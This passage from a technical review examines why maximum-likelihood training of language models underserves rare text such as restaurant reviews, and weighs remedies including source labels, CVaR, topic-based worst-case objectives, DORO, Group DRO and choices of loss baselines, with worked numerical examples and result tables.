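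They repeated the test with language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, comparing pairs of tokens according to a hidden order and modular addition. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies. Concentrating the same number of examples into fewer, more widely spaced batches again raised the loss on the comparison task. Gradients from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 (with a spread of 0.09) with the direction that the comparison task needed in a 20-million-parameter model, and practically zero in a billion-parameter model. The small model's figure is noisy, and both figures come from a selected set of neurons, so the evidence for interference is weaker than the evidence that size helps.

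A shortage of updates is hard to distinguish from a shortage of parameters, because an update has less effect in a model that soon overwrites it. In the Yelp experiment, though, forgetting between batches is very unlikely to have affected reviews as a whole. At a 10% share, a batch of 500 sentences contains about 50 reviews, so practically every batch included some. Forgetting could still have affected what the model learned about things that appear in only a few reviews.

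Limited capacity can also raise the loss without any such interference. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyse a bigram model that represents its vocabulary with random vectors of limited width. They derive how far the model's predictions fall short as a function of the width, the vocabulary size and how steeply word frequencies decline from common to rare words. The derived curves closely match experiments on two collections of English text.

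### Labelling the source

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, putting a special token before each useful biography reduced the damage done by junk from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model wasn't told in advance which source was valuable, so it must have learned during training that the token appeared with facts worth storing.

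A label should also remove the prior penalty. If a label identifies the next text as a review, the probability of a review is 1 from the start instead of 0.1. This works only if someone supplies the label when the model is in use. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested labels on artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated each sequence with one of 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and labelled half of the training sequences with some or all of these choices. All 32 grammars were equally likely, so the prior penalty for not knowing the grammar is at most log 32, or 3.47 nats per sequence. The loss was substantially lower when labels were supplied at test time. Without them, the models trained with labels did no better on average than a model trained without any.

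Higuchi and colleagues found that models trained with detailed labels were worse at inferring the grammar from short prompts. Given the first five tokens of a sequence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time. The model trained with three of the five choices as labels did so 7% of the time, and the model trained with all five never did. Given 25 tokens, all the models succeeded between 82% and 88% of the time. Doing badly on short prompts is a serious drawback for a model that has to recognise a rare genre from a few words, which is where the prior penalty is largest.

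Labelling documents with their web addresses speeds up training on real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's address in front of it and removed the addresses near the end of training, so that users would not need to supply them. This cut training by up to a third. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, whereas labels for topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference.

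Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same setup and traced the difference to how detailed the labels are. A fine-grained quality score worked as well as the web address. Free-form descriptions of topic and format, written by a language model, matched the ordinary model with 80 billion tokens, but a fixed scheme of 24 topics and 24 formats again gave no benefit. The prior penalty may explain why the fixed scheme failed. Even if all 576 combinations were equally common, not knowing the right one would add at most 6.4 nats per document to the loss, very little for a text of ordinary length.

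These studies measure the effect of labels mainly by average accuracy on general tasks, where the gains were modest. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, web addresses raised the average from 46.7% to 47.7%. The average does not show whether rare groups benefited more than common ones. The evidence that labels protect under-represented material still comes mainly from invented biographies.

### Testing the idea with known probabilities

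None of these experiments directly tests whether maximum likelihood gives common sentences too much probability. Doing so requires the true probability of each sentence, which nobody knows for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by making a language model the source of the data. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and let it generate text. Its output formed an artificial language in which they could calculate the probability of any sequence exactly. They then trained new models on a million of its sequences and measured, on 500,000 fresh ones,

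error = log(model's probability) − log(true probability)

A negative error means that the model underestimates a sequence's probability. The new models were two sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. All of them underestimated the probability of most sequences, and the error grew more than proportionally as sequences became rarer.

Some underestimation is expected from any imperfect model, because its average error over text drawn from the true distribution equals minus the KL divergence from that distribution to the model, and so is negative. The more informative result is that the error grows with rarity. Length could explain part of this, because long sequences are usually rare and small errors add up over their tokens. LeBrun and colleagues tested this by multiplying the average error per token by the sequence length, and found that the actual errors on long sequences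 were larger than that product.

They also tracked the error during training. It disappeared after about five passes for both rare and common sequences in the training set. The error remained for new sequences, as did the gap between rare and common ones. The models had therefore learned the rare sequences they trained on but failed to generalise to new rare sequences.

LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sequences, adding 500,000 new ones at a time. The errors shrank at first and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence of a permanent limit than it may look, because the last addition increased the data by less than 2%, and the error would have changed very little even if it was still falling slowly. A lack of parameters is also unlikely to explain the errors, because one of the models had the same architecture and size as the model that generated the language.

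If rare sequences get too little probability, others must get too much. LeBrun and colleagues found that the model did not overestimate the most common sequences. They then corrupted the test sequences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing one token at a time, up to 30 times. After a few changes the model's estimates were about right, and after more changes they were much too high. The model also overestimated random strings of tokens. At least some of the missing probability had therefore gone to ill-formed text.

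Log loss does little to prevent this. A model that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense, and is otherwise perfect, has a loss only 0.01 nats per text higher than a perfect model's. A model that gives zero probability to a sentence that occurs has an infinite loss. Spreading some probability very widely therefore avoids infinite loss while raising the average loss only slightly. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the same trade-off in n-gram models, where developers deliberately add a little probability to every word to avoid infinite perplexity, and the models then generate nonsense. Similarly, modern models leave some probability on other ways of splitting a text into tokens, though *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes the amount as typically small.

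The results support only part of Oren and colleagues' explanation. Maximum likelihood fit common sequences better than rare ones, but it did not overestimate the probability of the common ones. The prior penalty doesn't require overestimation either, since a perfect copy of the mixture gives news exactly its share of the probability and still does worse on reviews than a model of reviews alone would. "Favouring common sentences" is therefore a fair description of where the fit is best, but it misleadingly suggests that the missing probability goes to common sentences.

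Unlike the Yelp mixture, the artificial language has no groups, and a sequence is rare in it because its wording is improbable. A news sentence can be rare in this sense, and a stock phrase such as "great food" can be common even though it comes from a small group. LeBrun and colleagues add that their language is probably less structured than a natural one. In their experiments, errors were larger for languages with more predictable text, so they suspect that real language may be harder to fit.

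A model can assign a low probability to a sentence with rare words and still get its grammar right. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests this with pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, built from words of controlled frequency. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, even if both probabilities are low. When the grammatical contrast was visible in the form of the words, as in subject-verb agreement, models ranked the pairs about as well with rare words as with common ones, and sometimes better. Their rankings were less robust to rare words for other kinds of contrast.

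## Defining the worst case: which groups and which loss

Whichever of these causes dominates, reviews would suffer less if they carried more weight in training. A developer who knew that the model would handle only reviews could simply raise their share. Worst-case objectives are for developers who don't know the test text in advance. They have to specify an uncertainty set, which contains the distributions that the test text might follow, and a loss ℓ(x, q), which measures how badly a model q does on a text x. They then look for the model that minimises

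worst-case loss of q = maximum, over every p in the uncertainty set, of the average of ℓ(x, q) over p

For any test distribution in the set, this gives the guarantee

average of ℓ(x, q) over the test text ≤ worst-case loss of q

As Oren and colleagues point out, nothing on the right-hand side depends on the unknown test distribution.

Models A and B from the running example both have an average loss of 3.60 nats per token on the corpus. If the uncertainty set contains every mixture of news and reviews, A's worst-case loss is 4.50, its loss on reviews alone, while B's is 3.60 because its loss is the same on every mixture. The worst-case objective therefore ranks B above A, while maximum likelihood ranks them equally. But the inequality holds for any set and any loss, including unhelpful ones, and a careless choice of either can produce a much worse model than maximum likelihood does.

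### Limiting the set with CVaR

If the set contained every possible distribution, the worst one would consist of a single text, the one with the highest loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits how far the test may depart from the corpus. A distribution p belongs to its uncertainty set if

α × p(x) ≤ p_train(x) for every text x

No text can be more than 1/α times as frequent in the test distribution p as in the training distribution. Equivalently, the training distribution is a mixture that draws from p with probability α and from some other distribution with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.1, a test made up only of reviews qualifies, because reviews are 10% of the corpus. A test that includes text with zero probability in training never qualifies, however small that text's share.

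At α = 1, the set contains only the training distribution, so minimising the worst-case log loss is the same as maximum likelihood. Lowering α adds distributions, so the guarantee covers more possible tests, but the bound rises or stays the same. Suppose that only the shares of news and reviews can change. At α = 0.5, reviews can make up at most 20% of the test, and model A's worst-case loss is 3.70. At α = 0.1, its worst-case loss is 4.50.

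To build the worst distribution in the set, one starts with the texts that have the highest loss, raises each to its limit, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. Together these texts make up a fraction α of the corpus, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst α fraction. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give an equivalent formula:

CVaR = minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × average of max(ℓ(x, q) − η, 0)]

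The best η is the loss above which a text counts among the worst. Take ten equally frequent sentences with losses of 1 to 10 in steps of 1, and let α be 0.2. With η = 8, the formula gives 8 + 5 × 0.3 = 9.5, the average of the two highest losses.

CVaR is an upper bound on the loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the corpus, and computing it doesn't require knowing the groups. This makes it attractive when developers lack group labels, but it also means that the objective covers many subsets that nobody cares about.

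### Why protecting every subset rewards bad text

The toy corpus of six sentences shows the problem. One of its four news sentences, F, is ungrammatical. Suppose F has a probability of 0.001, each of the two reviews has 0.05, and the other three news sentences share the rest equally. If a model can assign any probabilities, the model with the lowest worst-case log loss is the distribution in the uncertainty set with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. At α = 0.1, this model gives F a probability of 0.01, ten times its true value, and about 0.2 to each of the other five. At α = 0.006 or below, all six sentences get one sixth, so the model would generate the ungrammatical sentence as often as any other.

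The probability of each review also rises, from 0.05 to about 0.2, so assigning nonsense a probability of 0.01 at α = 0.1 might be acceptable. The problem is worse in real corpora, where sentence fragments, garbled lists and typing errors vary so much that a model cannot learn them well, and their loss stays high throughout training. They can then fill much of the worst α fraction and displace ordinary reviews.

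Oren and colleagues tested this by removing the topics from their method, so that it minimized the worst-case loss over arbitrary sets of sentences, with α = 0.2. Perplexity on Yelp rose above 80 at every share of reviews in the corpus. With 10% reviews, maximum likelihood had a perplexity of 43, so the robust model was at least 0.62 nats per token worse, about twice the excess loss it was meant to remove. They explain that the worst group could consist entirely of disfluent sentences that match no real test. Sentence length may also have contributed. A sentence's log loss is summed over its tokens, so a long sentence can rank among the worst even if every token is fairly easy to predict.

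### Using topics as groups

Topic CVaR, the method that Oren and colleagues propose, lets only the shares of topics change and keeps the text inside each topic as it is. The condition becomes

α × p(g) ≤ w(g) for every group g

where w(g) is the group's share of the corpus and p(g) its share of the test. Take three topics with shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and average losses of 60, 40 and 30 nats per sentence. At α = 0.2, the topic with the highest loss can rise from 0.1 to 0.5 but no further. The topic with a loss of 40 fills the remaining half, which leaves nothing for the largest topic. The worst-case loss is 50, compared with an average of 35 over the corpus.

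A garbled sentence now affects the worst case only through its topic's average loss. If 1% of a topic's sentences have a loss of 10 nats per token and the rest have a loss of 3.5, the topic's average is only 0.065 nats higher than if every sentence had a loss of 3.5 (assuming sentences of equal length).

The method has to find the topics without labels. Oren and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which infers topics from words that tend to occur together and describes each topic as a distribution over words. LDA assigns every word of a sentence to a topic, and they put the whole sentence in the topic with the highest total probability. They chose ten topics because that gave stable clusters of sentences with similar meanings. The inferred topics worked almost as well as the true labels, Yelp and news.

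That agreement isn't guaranteed for other corpora. Suppose one topic contains both restaurant reviews and news stories about restaurants. Raising the topic's weight then raises both in proportion, and a test of reviews alone lies outside the uncertainty set. The objective protects reviews fully only if some combination of topics isolates them.

### Sources or finer clusters?

Most work on large training sets defines groups by source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, because collectors know where each file came from. Chen and colleagues describe this as the earliest and still the most common practice, but say it is often too coarse. They also warn that studies divide data differently, which affects whether their results transfer.

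Different source labels can cover practically the same kind of text. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) tries to estimate how much of a finished model's training data came from each source by classifying text the model generates. For the first LLaMA model, the accuracy of these estimates fell from 95% to 42% when the method treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, because C4 comes from Common Crawl and the classifier could not tell them apart. Under a worst-case objective with these two groups, moving weight between them would achieve little and could not protect a rare kind of text spread across both.

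Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, compared sources and topics on SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from seven sources. They converted each document into a vector representing its meaning, sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters, and combined these into 300. A language model named the clusters and merged them into 12 topics, such as science, law and entertainment. C4 and Common Crawl each contained most of the topics, whereas GitHub and the question site Stack Exchange were mainly about technology.

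They then used two existing methods to set the data proportions, once over the sources and once over the topics. Temperature sampling derives the proportions from the amount of text in each group. RegMix trains many very small models on different mixtures and uses regression to predict the best one. Each result comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens. The table shows each model's average accuracy on nine tasks. A model trained on randomly sampled tokens scored 43.5%.

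| Method | Seven sources | Twelve topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature sampling | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| RegMix | 43.9% | 44.4% |

Topics did better with both methods, although the differences are less than one percentage point. There are also twelve topics but only seven sources, and having more groups might help even if their boundaries are no more meaningful. Neither method trains for the worst case, so the results show that topics are useful groups for reweighting, but not that they protect rare text. The boundaries between topics are also unclear. When Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the most relevant topic, its first choice matched the assigned one only 57% of the time.

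Some other evidence supports finer groups. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DoReMi helped more on The Pile, with 22 domains, than on the GLaM dataset, with 8. In *GRAPE*, Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) saw more precise adjustments on ClimbLab, which has 20 clusters based on meaning, than on SlimPajama, which has seven sources. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the corpora differ in more than the number of groups (ClimbLab also has higher-quality text). In *R&B*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) also regroup data into finer clusters by meaning, arguing that predetermined domains can miss important differences in content.

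However, clustering by meaning has a drawback for restaurant reviews, which differ from news stories in format as well as subject. *Organize the Web* (2025) divided 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 clusters and compared them with separate labels for topic and format. The clusters agreed much more closely with topic than with format, with normalised mutual information (on a scale from 0 to 1) of about 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format. Using 576 clusters hardly changed the result. Finer clustering of this kind may therefore separate text about pizza from text about sushi long before it separates reviews from articles.

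Examples can also be clustered by how their loss changes over several training runs, rather than by meaning. In an experiment described in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, this worked significantly better than clustering by several kinds of vector representation. Such clusters reflect how hard examples are for a model to learn, which is closer to what a worst-case objective needs. But this method requires training models before the groups can be defined.

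Making the groups finer eventually brings back the problem with individual sentences. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) warn in *DoReMi* that with very fine groups, a worst-case objective can put all its weight on a small set of the worst examples. Small groups also give noisy estimates of the loss, and the highest of many noisy estimates is often high by chance. A sensible number of groups depends on the amount of data and on α, and none of these studies gives a general rule for choosing that number.

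### Outliers and contaminated data

Groups limit the influence of bad text but don't remove it. A clustering algorithm may well put garbled pages in their own cluster, and a worst-case objective would then give that cluster extra weight.

Zhai and colleagues studied how much harm outliers do, though with classifiers instead of language models. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples from the COMPAS dataset to predict whether people would commit another crime. They measured its accuracy for four overlapping demographic groups. CVaR was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group. Its accuracy jumped up and down during training while its loss fell steadily, so a failure to minimise the objective could not explain the problem.

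Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 examples. On the remaining data, CVaR was accurate and stable. This improvement may not be due only to removing outliers, because the procedure removed a fifth of the data, and dropping the hardest examples would make most datasets easier. *Contextures* (2025), which presents the experiment again, acknowledges that not all of the removed examples were outliers. A second test is more convincing. They flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which hurt ordinary training only slightly but made CVaR much less accurate and less stable.

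Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest loss in each training batch and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets.

| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, new offences | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA, blond hair in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
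| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On CivilComments, the only language dataset of the three, the difference between ordinary training and CVaR is well within the margins of error. The results also depend on group labels, which a developer may not have. Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with these labels to select the best version of each model, and found no satisfactory way to select it without them.

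An example can have a high loss because it is nonsense or merely because it is rare. If a dialect makes up 0.5% of a corpus and has the highest loss, DORO with ε = 0.01 can discard every example of it. On CelebA, the best ε was 0.005 and the smallest group made up about 0.008 of the data, so a slightly larger ε could have discarded the whole group. The best α with DORO was 0.25, about 30 times the 0.008 that the theory would suggest based on that group's share. The choice of α therefore doesn't simply determine which groups the finished model will serve well.

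*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) considers sets of distributions that allow a small amount of probability to move anywhere. In the worst distribution, outlying points then tend to move even further out, and if the loss has no upper limit, as with log loss, the worst-case loss is infinite for every model. CVaR avoids this by excluding text with zero probability in training, but it still gives extra weight to the most extreme points in the data. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* proposes admitting only distributions that satisfy stated assumptions about real data. Restricting the set to mixtures of topics applies a similar idea to text.

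Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue for treating bad data in the corpus, which arises before training, separately from a change of distribution, which arises afterwards. A method that handles both should reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when the distribution doesn't change, and to an ordinary worst-case objective when the data are clean. CVaR alone fails the first requirement because it keeps the highest losses, which an outlier-resistant method would drop. They also criticise DORO because its theoretical guarantees apply to the exact minimum of its objective, and nobody has shown that its training algorithm gets close to that minimum.

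Their own method guarantees that if someone corrupts a fraction ε of the training data in any way, the error in the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to √ε. The proof covers models whose prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, such as logistic regression. It uses a different type of uncertainty set, based on how far the inputs move. There is no comparable guarantee for neural language models in this work, so filtering the corpus before training remains the practical option. The choice of loss can also help.

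### Why raw log loss favours hard groups

Suppose the groups are sound and ℓ is the ordinary log loss. The group with the highest loss then gets the most weight, even if the model already predicts it about as well as any model could. In the running example, reviews were harder for model A than news, so the objective would help reviews. In the data that Oren and colleagues used, news is usually harder because newswire text has higher entropy than Yelp reviews, so the objective would help news instead.

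The highest-entropy rule from the toy corpus shows how strong this effect can be. If two groups have no sentences in common, and α allows any mixture of them, the best model gives them total probabilities in proportion to

e^H(reviews) : e^H(news)

where H is the entropy per sentence. Leaving out the ungrammatical sentence, the toy corpus has two equally likely reviews and three equally likely news sentences, so the ratio is 2 to 3 and news gets 60%. Real sentences have far more possible forms. If a typical review has an entropy of 42 nats (12 tokens at 3.5 nats each) and a typical news sentence 98 nats (25 tokens at 3.9), practically all the weight goes to news. An objective intended to protect the rare group then gives it even less weight than its 10% share of the corpus.

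Oren and colleagues found the same tendency in practice. When they kept topics as the groups but used raw log loss, the model did not collapse as it had with individual sentences. However, its performance on Yelp dropped more than the full method's as the share of reviews fell. They report that training focused almost entirely on difficult topics, such as long news stories.

Their solution is to subtract a baseline, the loss of the best possible model of the topic:

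ℓ(x, g, q) = log p(x | g) − log q(x)

The average of this quantity over a group's text is the KL divergence from the group to the model, so the objective becomes

minimise the maximum, over permitted group shares p(g), of the sum of p(g) × KL(group g ‖ q)

Unlike under maximum likelihood, the entropies matter here, because they differ between groups and so help determine which group counts as the worst.

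In the toy corpus, the best model for this objective gives news and reviews half of the probability each. Both groups then have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats per sentence. Compared with maximum likelihood, the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.69 for reviews, and rises from 0.11 to 0.69 for news. With K groups that share no text, the lowest divergence that all groups can share is log K, if α permits any mixture. Real topics overlap, so helping the worst group requires a smaller loss on the others. The divergences need not be equal, because a group that is easy to fit can stay below the maximum without affecting it.

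Changing the loss also changes the guarantee. It now limits how much worse the model does than the best model of the test text, so a user whose text is inherently unpredictable may still see a high perplexity.

### Choosing a baseline

Nobody knows the best achievable loss on real text, so developers must estimate it or use a substitute. The table applies several options to an invented model partway through training. The training corpus contains news, reviews and some scrambled text, in which a faulty program has put the words in random order. The best achievable losses for these groups are 3.90, 3.45 and 6.98 nats per token, respectively. The last row assumes that the next training step closes a tenth of the gap between each group's current loss and its best achievable loss. In that row, the group with the smallest figure counts as the worst.

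| Measure | News | Reviews | Scrambled text | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw log loss | 3.95 | 3.76 | 7.00 | Scrambled text |
| Log loss minus best achievable loss | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.02 | Reviews |
| Log loss minus loss of a bigram model | −1.65 | −1.14 | −0.05 | Scrambled text |
| Log loss minus loss of a reference network trained on the same corpus | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Reviews, narrowly |
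| Relative improvement in the next step | 0.13% | 0.82% | 0.03% | Scrambled text |

#### A bigram model for each topic

Oren and colleagues fitted a separate bigram model to each topic and used its loss as the baseline. Bigram models are quick to fit, even on a large corpus. Their loss is much higher than a neural network's, but if every baseline is too high by the same amount, all the baselined losses fall equally and the worst mixture stays the same.

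This becomes a problem when the error differs between groups. Predicting news or reviews well requires context from earlier in the sentence, which a bigram model ignores, so its loss on them is far above the best achievable. Scrambled text has no such structure, so a bigram model predicts it about as well as any model can. In the table, the network therefore appears to have made the least progress on scrambled text, and training would concentrate on it. Bigram baselines worked well enough in the Yelp experiment, where the topics consisted mostly of fluent English sentences. They are riskier for a corpus that mixes prose, code and badly extracted web pages.

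#### A reference network of the same size

Xie and colleagues replace the bigram models with a single neural network of the same size and architecture as the model in training, so that the two losses are on a similar scale. They train this reference network in the ordinary way, then find the worst groups by how much the model's loss exceeds the reference network's. Text with very high entropy gets little weight because both networks do badly on it. In an ablation, using only the model's own loss or only the reference network's gave lower downstream accuracy than using the difference.

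However, a reference network trained on the original mixture can have the same weakness that the objective is meant to fix. If reviews were rare in its corpus, its loss on reviews is too high, and a new model that does just as badly on them has almost no excess loss. In the table, the excess on reviews shrinks from 0.31 to 0.04, so close to the excess on other groups that noise could change their order. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference affects the result. They also tried repeating the procedure, training each new reference on the proportions from the previous round, which should reduce the problem if that round shifted weight toward the right groups.

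The unit used to measure loss can also change which group is worst. Oren and colleagues add up the loss over a sentence, while Xie and colleagues average it over tokens. Suppose two groups both have an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token, but one has sentences of 10 tokens and the other of 30. Their excess loss per token is equal, but per sentence it is 1 nat for the first group and 3 nats for the second.

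Xie and colleagues set the excess loss on a token to zero whenever the model beats the reference, because their optimiser needs non-negative losses. If the excess alternates between +1 and −1 nats, its true average is zero, but its average after this step is 0.5. A group on which the model and the reference disagree a lot from token to token can therefore look under-trained even if they are equally good at predicting it overall.

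#### Rate of improvement

GRAPE, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, does without a reference network. It measures how much the loss on each target task falls in one training step, relative to its current level:

rate of improvement = (loss before the step − loss after the step) / loss before the step

The tasks with the lowest rates get more weight. In GRAPE, these tasks are separate from the groups of training text, whose proportions the method also adjusts. Dividing by the current loss makes tasks with different loss levels easier to compare. Without this division, according to Fan and colleagues, the method tends to prioritise inherently easier tasks, because a task with a high loss can show a large absolute improvement while its relative progress is slow. They tested both versions, and a third that divides by a moving average of past losses, on 12 combinations of tasks. Dividing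 by the current loss gave the lowest average log loss, or tied for it, on seven, a modest advantage, and the differences were mostly small.

Slow improvement on a task can mean that the model has had too little training on it, or that it has nothing left to learn. The scrambled text in the table is only 0.02 nats from its best achievable loss, so it hardly improves, and a measure based on rate of improvement picks it as the worst case. Dividing by the current loss doesn't help, because that loss is almost entirely entropy. The measure is safest when the targets are clean and the model is still far from its best achievable loss on all of them. Fan and colleagues used established benchmarks and languages for which their models had no direct training data, which probably meets both conditions.

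#### The best loss on each group alone

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, treat the baseline as an explicit choice. They subtract a calibration constant r(g) from each group's average loss and minimise the maximum of

L(g) − r(g)

Setting all the constants equal gives the plain worst-case objective. This can go wrong if, for example, one group consists of images from bad cameras. The loss on that group is high whatever the model does, so training reduces it slightly even when doing so greatly raises the loss on every other group. Badly scanned books could have the same effect in a text corpus.

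They suggest setting r(g) to the lowest loss that the chosen type of model can reach when it serves only group g. This comes closest to the best achievable loss in the table, and the goal becomes a single model that does almost as well on each group as a specialist would. This choice requires training at least one model per group, which is realistic for seven sources but not for hundreds of clusters.

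A specialist trained only on a small group's text can give too high a constant because it has too little data. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend adding text from the other groups at a lower weight, and choosing the weight that gives the best result on the group's validation data. The Yelp experiment, in which a moderate amount of news helped with reviews, supports this advice.

Słowik and Bottou advise checking, before any worst-case training, whether these specialist losses are acceptable. A single model for all groups cannot do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. If it appears to, the constant was wrong. So if the specialist is not good enough, reweighting cannot solve the problem, and developers should look for better data or a better type of model. The shared model may also have to be larger than any specialist, because it has to handle all the groups.

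The constants can be chosen to reflect a policy as well as an estimate. Lowering r(g) means the model has to do better on that group, which might be justified for speakers of a dialect who would otherwise stop using a product and so contribute even less data to its next version. Which differences are acceptable depends on the application and can't be determined mathematically. No choice of constants can protect a group that is missing from the list, so Słowik and Bottou recommend first releasing the model on a trial basis, examining the cases on which it does worst, and starting again with an additional group if those cases have something in common.

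## Training against the worst mixture

Once the groups and the loss are fixed, the worst-case objective has the form

minimum over θ of [maximum over p of the sum over groups of p(g) × L(g, θ)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, p is the group weights that the uncertainty set permits, and L(g, θ) is the average loss on group g, usually minus a baseline so that hard groups don't dominate. The objective defines a game in which one player picks parameters to make the weighted loss small and the other, the adversary, picks weights to make it large. In practice the adversary is a formula that turns the groups' recent losses into weights.

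Solving either side of the game exactly takes a lot of compute. Finding the best parameters for given weights would take a full training run, and finding the exact worst weights would require computing the loss on the whole corpus after every step. A single batch gives only noisy estimates of the losses. Training algorithms therefore alternate between adjusting the weights a little and adjusting the parameters a little.

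### The topic CVaR algorithm

The algorithm that Oren and colleagues developed for topic CVaR repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch from the corpus in its natural proportions and compute the loss on each sentence.
2. Update two running figures for each topic, its share of the training text and its average loss so far.
3. Sort the topics by average loss, highest first. Going down the list, give each topic a weight equal to its share divided by α, or whatever remains of the total of 1 if that is less.
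4. Multiply each sentence's gradient by its topic's weight divided by its topic's share, and update the parameters.

The table adds the gradient multipliers to the earlier example with α = 0.2 and topic losses of 40, 30 and 60, which comes from Oren and colleagues. (Their printed shares of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 1.1. Using 0.7 for the second topic corrects this and leaves the answer unchanged.)

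| Topic | Average loss | Training share | Share divided by α | Weight | Gradient multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| First | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 30 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The multipliers average 1 over the corpus, so the typical training step stays about the same size. But 70% of the sentences now have no effect on the model, even though processing them still takes computation.

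The weights can also jump when a noisy loss estimate changes slightly. If the second topic's average loss rose from just below 40 to just above it, that topic would get the remaining 0.5 of the total weight, and the first topic's multiplier would drop from 2.5 to 0. Averaging the losses over time makes such jumps rarer, but a plain average also keeps counting the high losses from the start of training. Oren and colleagues therefore used an exponentially weighted moving average, in which older losses gradually count less.

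They made two more changes because training could become unstable at small α. They set a floor of 0.1 on the multipliers, so the second topic in the example would keep a tenth of its ordinary gradient. They also never set α below 0.2, even when reviews made up only a tenth of the corpus. With all three changes, the model reliably converged to similar validation losses.

However, the minimum α limits which mixtures the guarantee covers. At α = 0.2, a group with a tenth of the corpus can make up at most half of any mixture in the uncertainty set. A test made up only of reviews lies outside the set, so the formal guarantee does not cover the hardest case in the Yelp experiment.

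Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, explain why a small α makes gradients noisy. They study CVaR over individual examples, where only about a fraction α of a random batch contributes to the gradient and each contribution is multiplied by 1/α. With a batch of 500 and α = 0.02, the update would depend on about ten examples, each multiplied by 50. Their bound on the error of an estimated CVaR is proportional to 1/(α√N) for N examples, so lowering α from 1 to 0.1 requires a hundred times as many examples for the same bound. They instead begin with uniform sampling and gradually draw hard examples more often, which makes the large multipliers unnecessary.

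### The Group DRO update

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also saw instability with the topic CVaR algorithm in some settings. Their Group DRO algorithm changes the existing weights gradually instead of choosing the worst groups afresh at every step:

new weight of g = old weight of g × exp(η × loss on g) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

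The step size η controls how fast the weights move. Suppose η is 1, news and reviews each have a weight of 0.5, and their excess losses are 0.1 and 0.3 nats, respectively. The products are 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 for news and 0.5 × e^0.3 = 0.675 for reviews. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.45 for news and 0.55 for reviews. The model then takes a gradient step on the loss with these weights.

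Only the difference between the losses matters, so excess losses of 1.3 and 1.1 would give the same result. If the difference persists, the weight on reviews reaches 0.88 after ten such steps and 0.98 after twenty. Ideally, the extra weight lowers the loss on reviews long before that, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal.

Both algorithms add little computation. Sorting ten topics or computing ten exponentials takes almost no time next to a training step, and Sagawa and colleagues measured a difference of less than 5% in run time between Group DRO and ordinary training. Fitting the baselines or training a reference model can take much more computation. Group DRO is the more stable algorithm because a small change in a loss causes only a small change in the group weights. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, for convex losses, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion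 to 1/√T over T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound grows with the number of groups. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof is only a guide for language models.

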